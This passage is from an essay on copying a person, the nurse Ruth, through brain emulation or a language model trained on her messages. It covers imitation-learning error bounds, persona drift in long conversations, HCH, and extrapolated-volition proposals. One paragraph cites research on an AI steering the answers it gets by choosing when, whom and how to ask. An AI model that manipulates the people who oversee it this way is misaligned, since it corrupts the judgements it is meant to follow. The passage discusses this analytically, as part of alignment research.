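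The original wiring mattered, but less than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote a rule that steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The connectome supplied a single number, which determined whether the fly turned towards the smell or away from it, and how sharply. When the researchers replaced that number with a constant in another arena with three odour sources, the fly with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 sources on average, up from 0.10.

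Trained models can also be compared in this way. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a network with a fly's wiring learned to move a virtual fly faster and more accurately than other networks did. This suggests that the wiring is a good starting point for controlling a fly's body, but it doesn't show that the trained network controls the body the way a fly's brain does.

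An engineer could easily make the same mistake with a person. Suppose he connects a model of Ruth's brain to a language model fine-tuned on her messages. The replies would be in lower case and mention the kettle even if the brain model contributed nothing. He could check by swapping in a model of another nurse's brain. If the replies still sounded like Ruth, the likeness must have come from the messages.

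### Ruth's brain or anybody's

A good emulation of a fly still might not resemble the particular fly that researchers scanned. Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly's wiring and tested its predictions on other flies. Researchers also modelled eye movements from one zebrafish's wiring and checked the model against recordings of 20 other zebrafish. These tests succeeded because the animals share those circuits. An equivalent test of Ruth's emulation might show that it blinks, understands English and dislikes pain, but an emulation of almost anyone would do the same.

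Even between worms of the same sex and age, up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ, and nobody knows how much this affects their behaviour. Genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they tend to turn left or right.

These habits would make a good test. Researchers could record which way each of ten flies prefers to turn, map all ten nervous systems and emulate them with the same settings. If every emulation matched its own fly, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would match all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. None of the fly models described here has been tested this way.

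It would also show how accurate a scan has to be. In Minnick and colleagues' three-source arena, the virtual fly still reached 2.5 sources on average after losing 20% of its neurons at random. An emulation can therefore lose a lot of detail and still behave in ways typical of its species. If Ruth's memory of the purse depends on a few thousand synapses, an emulation could lose that memory and still hold an ordinary conversation.

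Memory is the most obvious thing to test in an emulation of a person. Zanichelli and colleagues compare an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the language model would probably make something up, while a true emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

Before she died, Ruth could write down 100 things she had never told anyone and seal them in an envelope. For each one, somebody who knew her well would invent three false versions that seemed equally likely. A copy with no access to her memories would pick the true version about 25 times. A score of 60 would be strong evidence that the scan had preserved something only she knew. She would have to be willing to write about the purse, but nobody would need to read it until the emulation had answered.

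Simulating as many neurons as a human brain has isn't enough to reproduce a particular person. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion, but they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The scan captured some of his anatomy but hardly any of the detail that might store his memories.

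### Whether memories survive in a preserved brain

A scan can recover Ruth's memories only if they depend on structures that last after her brain stops working. There is some evidence that they do. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients usually wake with their old memories, so long-term memories can't depend on continuous activity. But cooling also preserves molecules inside the synapses, which a map of connections might leave out.

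In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?* About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses. The respondents didn't agree on which physical details a scan would have to capture.

The survey also asked how likely it was that anyone could, in principle, extract long-term memories from a static picture of a brain's structure. The median answer was about 40%, and about the same for creating a working emulation from a preserved brain. These figures estimate the chance that the method could work at all, not the share of Ruth's memories that would survive.

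All three researchers have an interest in preserving brains. Kendziorra runs a company that stores people's bodies after death, McKenzie works on brain preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of it. Neuroscientists who think the idea absurd may also have been less likely to reply. Even so, the answers show that many researchers take the possibility seriously and few regard it as settled.

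### When it might happen

The neuroscientists in the survey also predicted the dates of the first emulations, with median answers of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons is more optimistic. He used to find the idea of emulation absurd, but now expects readers of his essay to live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in "the next few decades".

His case is stronger for the map, where costs have fallen and the remaining work is clear, than for the model. Scientists have had a map of the worm's 300 or so neurons since 1986, and the OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way to food as a real worm does. If a complete map were nearly enough to emulate a brain, somebody should have emulated the worm by now.

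Zanichelli and colleagues reply that the early projects had a map of the worm's nervous system but lacked the tools to record and stimulate its neurons while it moved. Those tools now exist, so the next ten years of work on worms should be more informative than the last forty. If researchers can record and map a worm's nervous system thoroughly and still can't predict what the worm will do, forecasts of human brain emulation will look much too early.

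A reviewer of the sphinx paper doubts that more data will be enough, because nobody knows which properties of a neuron matter or how precisely to measure them. The reviewer cites Blue Brain, a Swiss project that spent years building detailed simulations of rodent brain tissue, as a failure to learn from. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that researchers don't know which biological details an emulation needs. They propose to find out by collecting every kind of data on small animals and seeing which data a model doesn't need.

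Ruth is fifty-six, so if the median forecast is right, she would be about 155 when the first human emulation ran. If she died at eighty-five, somebody would have to preserve her brain within hours, using a method chosen before anyone knew which details mattered, and store it for about seventy years.

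## Running a copy faster or making it smarter

An emulation of Ruth and a copy that uses a language model would both be programs, so a faster computer would run either one faster. Some people also hope to use copies for *extrapolation*, which means working out what the target would think or want with more time, knowledge or ability. For example, a hospital might ask what Ruth would say about assisted dying if she had a year to study it. Giving the copy an extra year mostly takes computing power, but making it wiser requires someone to decide first which of Ruth's present habits are mistakes.

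### A thousand times faster

At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would get through 1,000 days of thinking in one day:

1,000 days ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7 years

Speed alone doesn't change what a copy does in a given situation. If Ruth can't follow a mathematical proof however long she looks at it, a copy of her that runs a thousand times faster won't follow it either. But work that needs only patience and would take Ruth six months would take the copy less than four and a half hours.

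Conversation would suffer most, because everyone else would still live at ordinary speed. If her sister took a minute to answer a text, the copy would wait nearly seventeen hours by its own clock. A ten-minute phone call would last a week for the copy, and each word would take nearly seven minutes. The engineer could pause the copy while it waited, but if it spent most of the day paused, it would get little thinking done.

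Rest is a smaller problem. An emulation accurate enough to think like Ruth would presumably get tired like her too, but eight hours of sleep would take it 29 seconds. A language model doesn't get tired, but its prompt fills up. If a copy wrote out its thoughts at 160 words a minute for sixteen hours of each of its own days, it would produce about 150 million words in one real day.

Much of what Ruth learns comes from patients, colleagues and the news, and none of that would arrive any faster for the copy. It could read a small library by the weekend, but it would receive a daily newspaper only once every 2.7 years of its own time. If it could learn, it would also age, and after a month it would have 82 more years of experience than Ruth. Roberts and DelVecchio found that the personalities of people Ruth's age are fairly stable over seven years, but those people spend the seven years among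 families and colleagues. A fast copy would get through seven years in about two and a half days, with only other copies for company at its own speed.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the copy makes one choice per subjective minute and matches Ruth on all but one choice in 1,000. Ruth takes about one waking day to make 1,000 choices, while a fast copy takes one real minute. On average, one of the copy's choices will be a mistake. If that mistake affects nothing else, the other 999 choices will still match hers.

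But each choice affects the situation the copy faces next. If the copy wrongly accepts a Saturday shift, it has to turn up, and Ruth's messages may contain no example of how she behaves on a Saturday she agreed to work. The acceptance also becomes part of the copy's record, which makes accepting the next Saturday seem more like her. Robots trained on recordings of an expert have the same problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a small error can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another.

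In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this could get. If a copy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each of T steps, its total loss is at most about εT², or T if that is smaller. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the copy never gets back on track, so it loses that step and all the remaining ones, T − t + 1 in total. The average loss is therefore

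ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1), added up over every t from 1 to T

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, εT² is 1,000, so the copy could get everything wrong and still be within the bound. The sum is 368, still more than a third of the day.

| Steps | Average loss if mistakes have no consequences | Average loss if the copy never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
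| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

A fast copy would reach 10,000 steps, the bottom row of the table, in ten minutes. It would only get there sooner, because speed doesn't make any single step less accurate.

The bound assumes that the target always does the same thing in the same situation, which Ruth doesn't. It is also a worst-case bound, and mistakes are easier to recover from in ordinary life. The ward manager might ring to ask whether she really meant Saturday, giving the copy another chance to refuse.

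The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument about language models, which a reader explains in the comments on MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it writes at length, more and more of the text it is continuing is its own. In a commentary on a chess game, it might write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model treats the capture as a fact, and its later moves stop making sense. Another reader replied that people also make such mistakes but notice and correct them, and that ChatGPT could do the same. The first reader had tried this and found that ChatGPT hardly ever spotted its own illegal moves.

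That exchange concerned the models of 2023, and later ones may correct themselves more often. Another reader suggested a good test, having a model play several games in a row. Its play should get worse with each game if LeCun is right, but not if models recover from their mistakes.

### Asking the target to check

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, also published a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The engineer trains a copy on examples of what the expert did, then lets the copy act and records the situations it gets into. The expert says what she would have done in each situation. The engineer adds her answers to the examples, trains the copy again and repeats the process. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert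 says whether she agrees with what the copy did and, if not, what it should have done.

With enough rounds, the copy's extra loss is at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one mistake could add to the loss if the expert took over straight afterwards. This limit grows in proportion to T instead of T². If Ruth would need only one step to correct a mistake, a copy with ε = 0.001 would lose at most about one step in 1,000, plus the constant.

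Turchin corrected his sideload in a similar way, but his standard questions wouldn't have shown him how it behaved in situations created by its own mistakes.

Ruth couldn't keep up with a fast copy. If it made one choice a minute for sixteen hours of each of its own days, it would make 960,000 choices in a real day. If she took ten seconds to check each one, she would need 333 eight-hour days. She could check a random thousandth in under three hours, which would give her a rough idea of how often the copy went wrong but leave nearly all its mistakes uncorrected. Software could pick out unusual situations for her to check, if it could recognise them. The engineer could also restart the copy from a checked version after each of its days. That would keep T down to about 1,000, but the copy would lose whatever it had learned.

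After a while, Ruth might not be able to judge whether the copy is still accurate. If it has read about assisted dying for a year and now disagrees with her, it may have made a mistake, or it may have changed its mind as she would have done. She can't tell which without doing the same year of reading herself.

### Drift in long conversations

Researchers have measured *persona drift*, the tendency of language models to stray from a character during long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from 2023, talked to itself. They suggested that the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation grows because the model has more other text to take into account. Also in 2024, Yan and colleagues found that models gradually stopped following the rules users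 had given them and returned to their default behaviour. A copy of Ruth that returned to its default behaviour would start capitalising its sentences and offering to help.

Newer models drift too, but some much more than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far 23 models from 10 organisations moved from their usual assistant manner during long programming sessions. Some changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one stayed nearly the same throughout a test of up to 1,500 steps. Scores for Anthropic's models ranged from −0.05 to 0.83, a spread of nearly 30% of the scale. Neither knowing who made a model nor knowing whether it reasons before answering was enough to predict how much it would drift. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, which programmers do to save room, didn't reliably undo the change.

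*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked inside three open models for a pattern of activity that distinguishes the usual assistant from other characters. The models drifted furthest from the assistant in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy, and hardly drifted in ones about programming. The programming result seems to contradict *ContextEcho*, but the two studies used different models and measures, and the programming sessions in *ContextEcho* were very long. People who talk to a copy of a dead relative, or ask a copy about assisted dying, are having the kinds of conversation in which these three models drifted most.

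Both studies started with the assistant, but a copy of Ruth would start as Ruth, so the method in *SPASM* (2026) would suit it better. At set points in a conversation, the researchers ask a simulated person the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivations. A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and the distance from the first answer measures the drift. A change of wording alone should make little difference, but the distance would also grow if the simulated person changed their mind after hearing a good argument. To separate drift from persuasion, an engineer would have to put the real Ruth through the same conversation and ask her the same questions afterwards.

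A copy may struggle to stay in character when it talks to other copies. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the idea that, without a human to talk to, a model settles into whichever character its training reinforced most. It also cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues, which found that telling groups of models to debate made their characters less stable.

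### Why a smarter copy needs more than imitation

Keeping a copy accurate means preventing changes, but making it smarter means changing it on purpose. To make it smarter, an engineer has to separate what the person wants (the reward) from how they choose actions to get it (the planner), and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

An engineer who only wants to imitate Ruth can use either reading of why she buys cigarettes on Fridays, but the two give opposite results once he tries to improve her. On the ordinary reading, she buys them because she gives too little weight to later harm when she is in the shop. If the engineer corrects this error, the improved copy doesn't buy them. On the rational reading, buying cigarettes is simply what she wants. Her planner has no error to correct, so a smarter copy still buys them and perhaps finds a cheaper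 shop.

Building the copy on a very capable language model, so that the ability is already there, isn't enough to avoid this, and Yudkowsky's essay helps to explain why. He was answering the claim that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somebody who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" can choose 83 and 97 first and multiply them, but a model that has seen only "8,051 =" has to find the factors. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, it would need to know how the experiment turned out.

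A model that imitates a person's mistakes has to predict both what the person will get wrong and what they will write instead. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows you well enough to play your errors, and argues that guessing them correctly "doesn't mean the actress is just as error-prone as you".

Some readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that brains also predict what their senses will detect, and that perfect prediction would be just as hard for them. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to show that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. Another doubted that real models would ever predict so well, and added that a model that did would still write only what a human would have written, because anything cleverer would be a prediction error.

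The better the actress, the less of her own ability she shows while playing Ruth. Similarly, a good copy shows little of the underlying model's own knowledge. The copies that Toubia and colleagues built knew more about the United Nations than the participants did. That extra knowledge came from the model, so it made the copies worse imitations rather than improved versions of the participants.

Suppose the engineer now tells the actress to play Ruth as she would be if she were wiser. The actress can leave out some of Ruth's mistakes, but she has to decide whether smoking and refusing Saturdays count as mistakes. She will probably rely on her own idea of wisdom. The result may be the language model's opinions written in Ruth's style, in lower case and with a mention of the kettle.

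### Many copies working together

Christiano's approach uses many copies, each as clever as the target. In his scheme, HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way. If Ruth's copy had ten minutes to advise on assisted dying, it could ask one copy to summarise the law and another to find out what happened in countries that allow it.

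The numbers grow quickly. If each copy consults five others, down to five levels below the first, then

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 copies

At ten minutes each, the copies would do 651 hours of work. Every copy starts as Ruth is today and stops after ten minutes, so none has long to drift. One reader of *Solving math problems by relay* also points out that it is much easier to collect examples of what someone does in ten minutes than in ten years. An engineer could then train a model to give the same answers as the whole group, let copies of that model consult one another, and repeat the process.

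Short runs replace one kind of compounding error with another, because a mistake near the bottom can spoil the answer at the top. If each of the 3,906 copies is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999³⁹⁰⁶, or about 2%, so the copies would have to check one another's work.

EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* shows both the benefit and the problem, using GPT-3 to work out sums with brackets inside brackets.

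| Levels of nesting | Correct when solved in steps | Correct when solved at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Dividing the work helped at every level, but accuracy still fell as the sums got deeper. Current models are far better at arithmetic than GPT-3, from 2020, but any method fails more often when more steps have to go right.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe an experiment by Ought, a research organisation, in dividing work among people. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the code and notes to somebody who hadn't seen it. They started 40 problems and solved four.

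The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One person could often have solved a problem in that time, but the volunteers spent much of it catching up. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people in a row failed to fix a mistake in a single line of code.

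Goldhaber and Evans don't think the result is much evidence about the general idea, because the players were new to it and few of them worked on each problem. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) calls its experiments exploratory. Ought also tested Mosaic, software that divides a question into a tree of smaller ones, a structure closer to HCH than a chain.

Copies of one person might do better or worse than these volunteers. They would find one another's notes easier to follow, since Ruth knows what she means by her own abbreviations, but they would also share her blind spots. Forty-one different programmers missed that line of code, and if Ruth tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, adding thousands of copies of her won't help catch it.

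HCH also needs a lot of data. One reader assumed that no individual could supply enough, so the model at its centre would have to imitate a blend of many people. The resulting group might be very capable, but nobody could attribute its conclusions to Ruth.

### What Fred would want

A different proposal is to ask what people would want if they were better informed and better at thinking. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and calls this his *volition*.

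Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" suggests giving an extremely powerful AI the goal of doing what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Thought faster" includes thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.

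Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong when extrapolating a person. *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable, so Ruth might end up on either side of a question. *Muddle* means that her wishes contradict each other, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. The distance is short if she smokes "light" cigarettes for her health and would switch if she learned that they are no safer. It is medium if she would need months of reading and argument to see the point, and long if she would find her own conclusion incomprehensible.

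Yudkowsky uses a harder case to decide which wishes count. Fred plans to kill Steve and claims he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this belief would grow stronger as he matured. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

Ruth's craving for cigarettes seems similar, because she says she doesn't want to have it. Her dislike of the ward manager is harder to classify. Without it she might accept more Saturdays, but she has never said she wished to like the manager. Yudkowsky assumes that an AI could read Fred's mind directly, and describes the step from there to his volition only as "something complicated". That step would have to include a rule for telling Fred's wants from his mistakes.

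He also says that a model of what people would want shouldn't show what each of them would become alone in a padded cell, because people grow up by dealing with one another. A single copy running at 1,000 times human speed would be similarly isolated.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. His terms are still useful for discussing a single person, though the full proposal would combine the wishes of everyone alive.

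### Picking out a person by a recording

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal of this kind precisely. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI, but believed it was the first exact definition that wasn't obviously terrible. The idea is to pick out one person mathematically, give that person ideal conditions for thinking, and accept the verdict. As Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts it, the value U of a possible world w is

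U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

This is a definition even if nobody carries out the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to state but practically impossible to compute. Christiano hoped that a powerful AI could estimate the answer well enough to act on it.

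To pick out Ruth, an engineer would record everything that reached her senses over some period and everything she did in response. He would then define her as the simplest computer program that turns those inputs into those outputs. Finally, he would specify new inputs, such as a quiet room with a powerful computer and as many years as she liked. Whatever the program eventually produced would count as her considered judgement.

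Christiano (2011) points out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe follows fixed laws and has a short description, the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour may be one that simulates the whole universe. The program would also need to locate Ruth to read off what she did. Specifying her position to the nearest metre in the observable universe, and the time to the nearest second, takes only about 330 bits, while a description of her brain could take billions. But the engineer could not move Ruth to a quiet room, because this program would contain no separate model of her.

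Another danger is that the simplest program describes somebody with far greater resources who is simulating her. The program would match the recording perfectly, but the simulator could give any answer after the recorded period ended.

Another objection is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of a person would behave nothing like them. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a discussion of his proposal, Christiano argues that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a model with a small fault would soon make a bad prediction, and the recording would rule it out. This is convincing for faults that affect everyday behaviour. It doesn't apply to Ruth's memory of the purse, since a model without that memory could match years of recordings.

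Christiano's proposal avoids the problem of planner and reward because the engineer doesn't have to decide whether smoking is a mistake. He only needs an accurate imitation of Ruth, and the imitated Ruth decides for herself after thinking about it. But he still has to make the normative assumption that what she says after years in a quiet room is a better guide to her values than what she does in the shop on Friday.

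### Whether the route decides the answer

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the details contain many more hidden assumptions. If the model of Ruth never gets hungry, it may think more clearly and be more generous, but may also lose some sympathy for people who are hungry. The engineer must choose how long to run it, where it lives and whether it can go for a walk. Any of these choices might change the verdict, and people have far weaker intuitions about how long to run a simulation than about right and wrong.

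The order in which the copy hears arguments might also matter. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI could steer the answers it gets by choosing when to ask, whom to ask and how to phrase the question. Many people would pull a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person, but would not push someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally very similar. A reader objects in *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* that basic principles don't determine people's moral views, which depend heavily on the people around them and on what earns status among them.

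A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how much the order could matter. Suppose Ruth's copy begins with one reason for a tobacco ban and one against. Each day it thinks of another, and the chance that the new reason supports a ban equals the share of its existing reasons that do. With three reasons for and one against, the chance is three in four. After a few years, a copy's balance of reasons barely changes, but that balance is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100% in favour. One copy in ten will finish with over 90% of its reasons supporting a ban and another one in ten with under 10%, although they all started out identical. Running the copies for longer doesn't reduce these differences.

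Now suppose that only half of the new reasons come from what the copy already believes. The other half come from outside evidence, which favours a ban four times out of five. The final share in favour, x, must then satisfy

x = 0.5 × x + 0.5 × 0.8

so x = 0.8, and every copy ends up there whatever order it met the arguments in. Extra time is therefore likely to help when facts can correct a mistake, such as Ruth's belief about light cigarettes. It is less clear what would play that part for values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the possibility that the right answer stands out like a beacon, so that anyone who thinks for long enough will find it, but doubts that this is certain enough to bet the future on.

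Even if the copies did agree, nobody could check that they were right about what Ruth would think after 500 years, because the real Ruth won't live that long. The engineer could test a shorter extrapolation by giving Ruth and her copy the same three books on assisted dying, sealing the copy's conclusion and comparing it with Ruth's a month later. But success over a month is only weak evidence about 500 years, since errors compound.

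Agreement could also mean that the copies had stopped being Ruth. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* describes a method that runs many possible continuations of a person and combines them. It measures how far each one has strayed from the original person, to avoid reporting a stranger's views. One reader objected that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. If an engineer removed every error from the copies of Ruth, Sam and Joan, and all three then held the same opinions, those opinions might be true, but he would no longer need data about any of the three people to produce them.

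Defenders of extrapolation can reply that it was never meant to require complete agreement. Ruth's real opinions in ten years will depend on which books she happens to read, and people will still regard them as hers. Yudkowsky accepts that different versions of Fred would reach different conclusions. Where they diverge, he wants the AI to leave the options open and wait for people to decide. He would also give a person's distant future selves more power to stop things than to start them. If they placed an enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that would justify sparing the cheesecakes that exist, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. If the results were too chaotic to use, the process should stop in a way everyone could see.

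In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano prefers indirect instructions, such as doing what people want and asking them when the time comes, to a detailed list of values. He thinks indirect instructions are less fragile because the model of the person only has to be good enough to show what the instruction means.

If Ruth were unconscious, a doctor could apply this by running 100 copies of her, giving them the relevant arguments in different orders, and counting how many refused the treatment. If 52 refused, the copies couldn't settle the matter, and he should talk to her sister. A count of 97 would be more useful, but before relying on it he should run 100 copies of Joan on the same language model. If 97 of those refused too, the answer might have come from the model rather than from Ruth.
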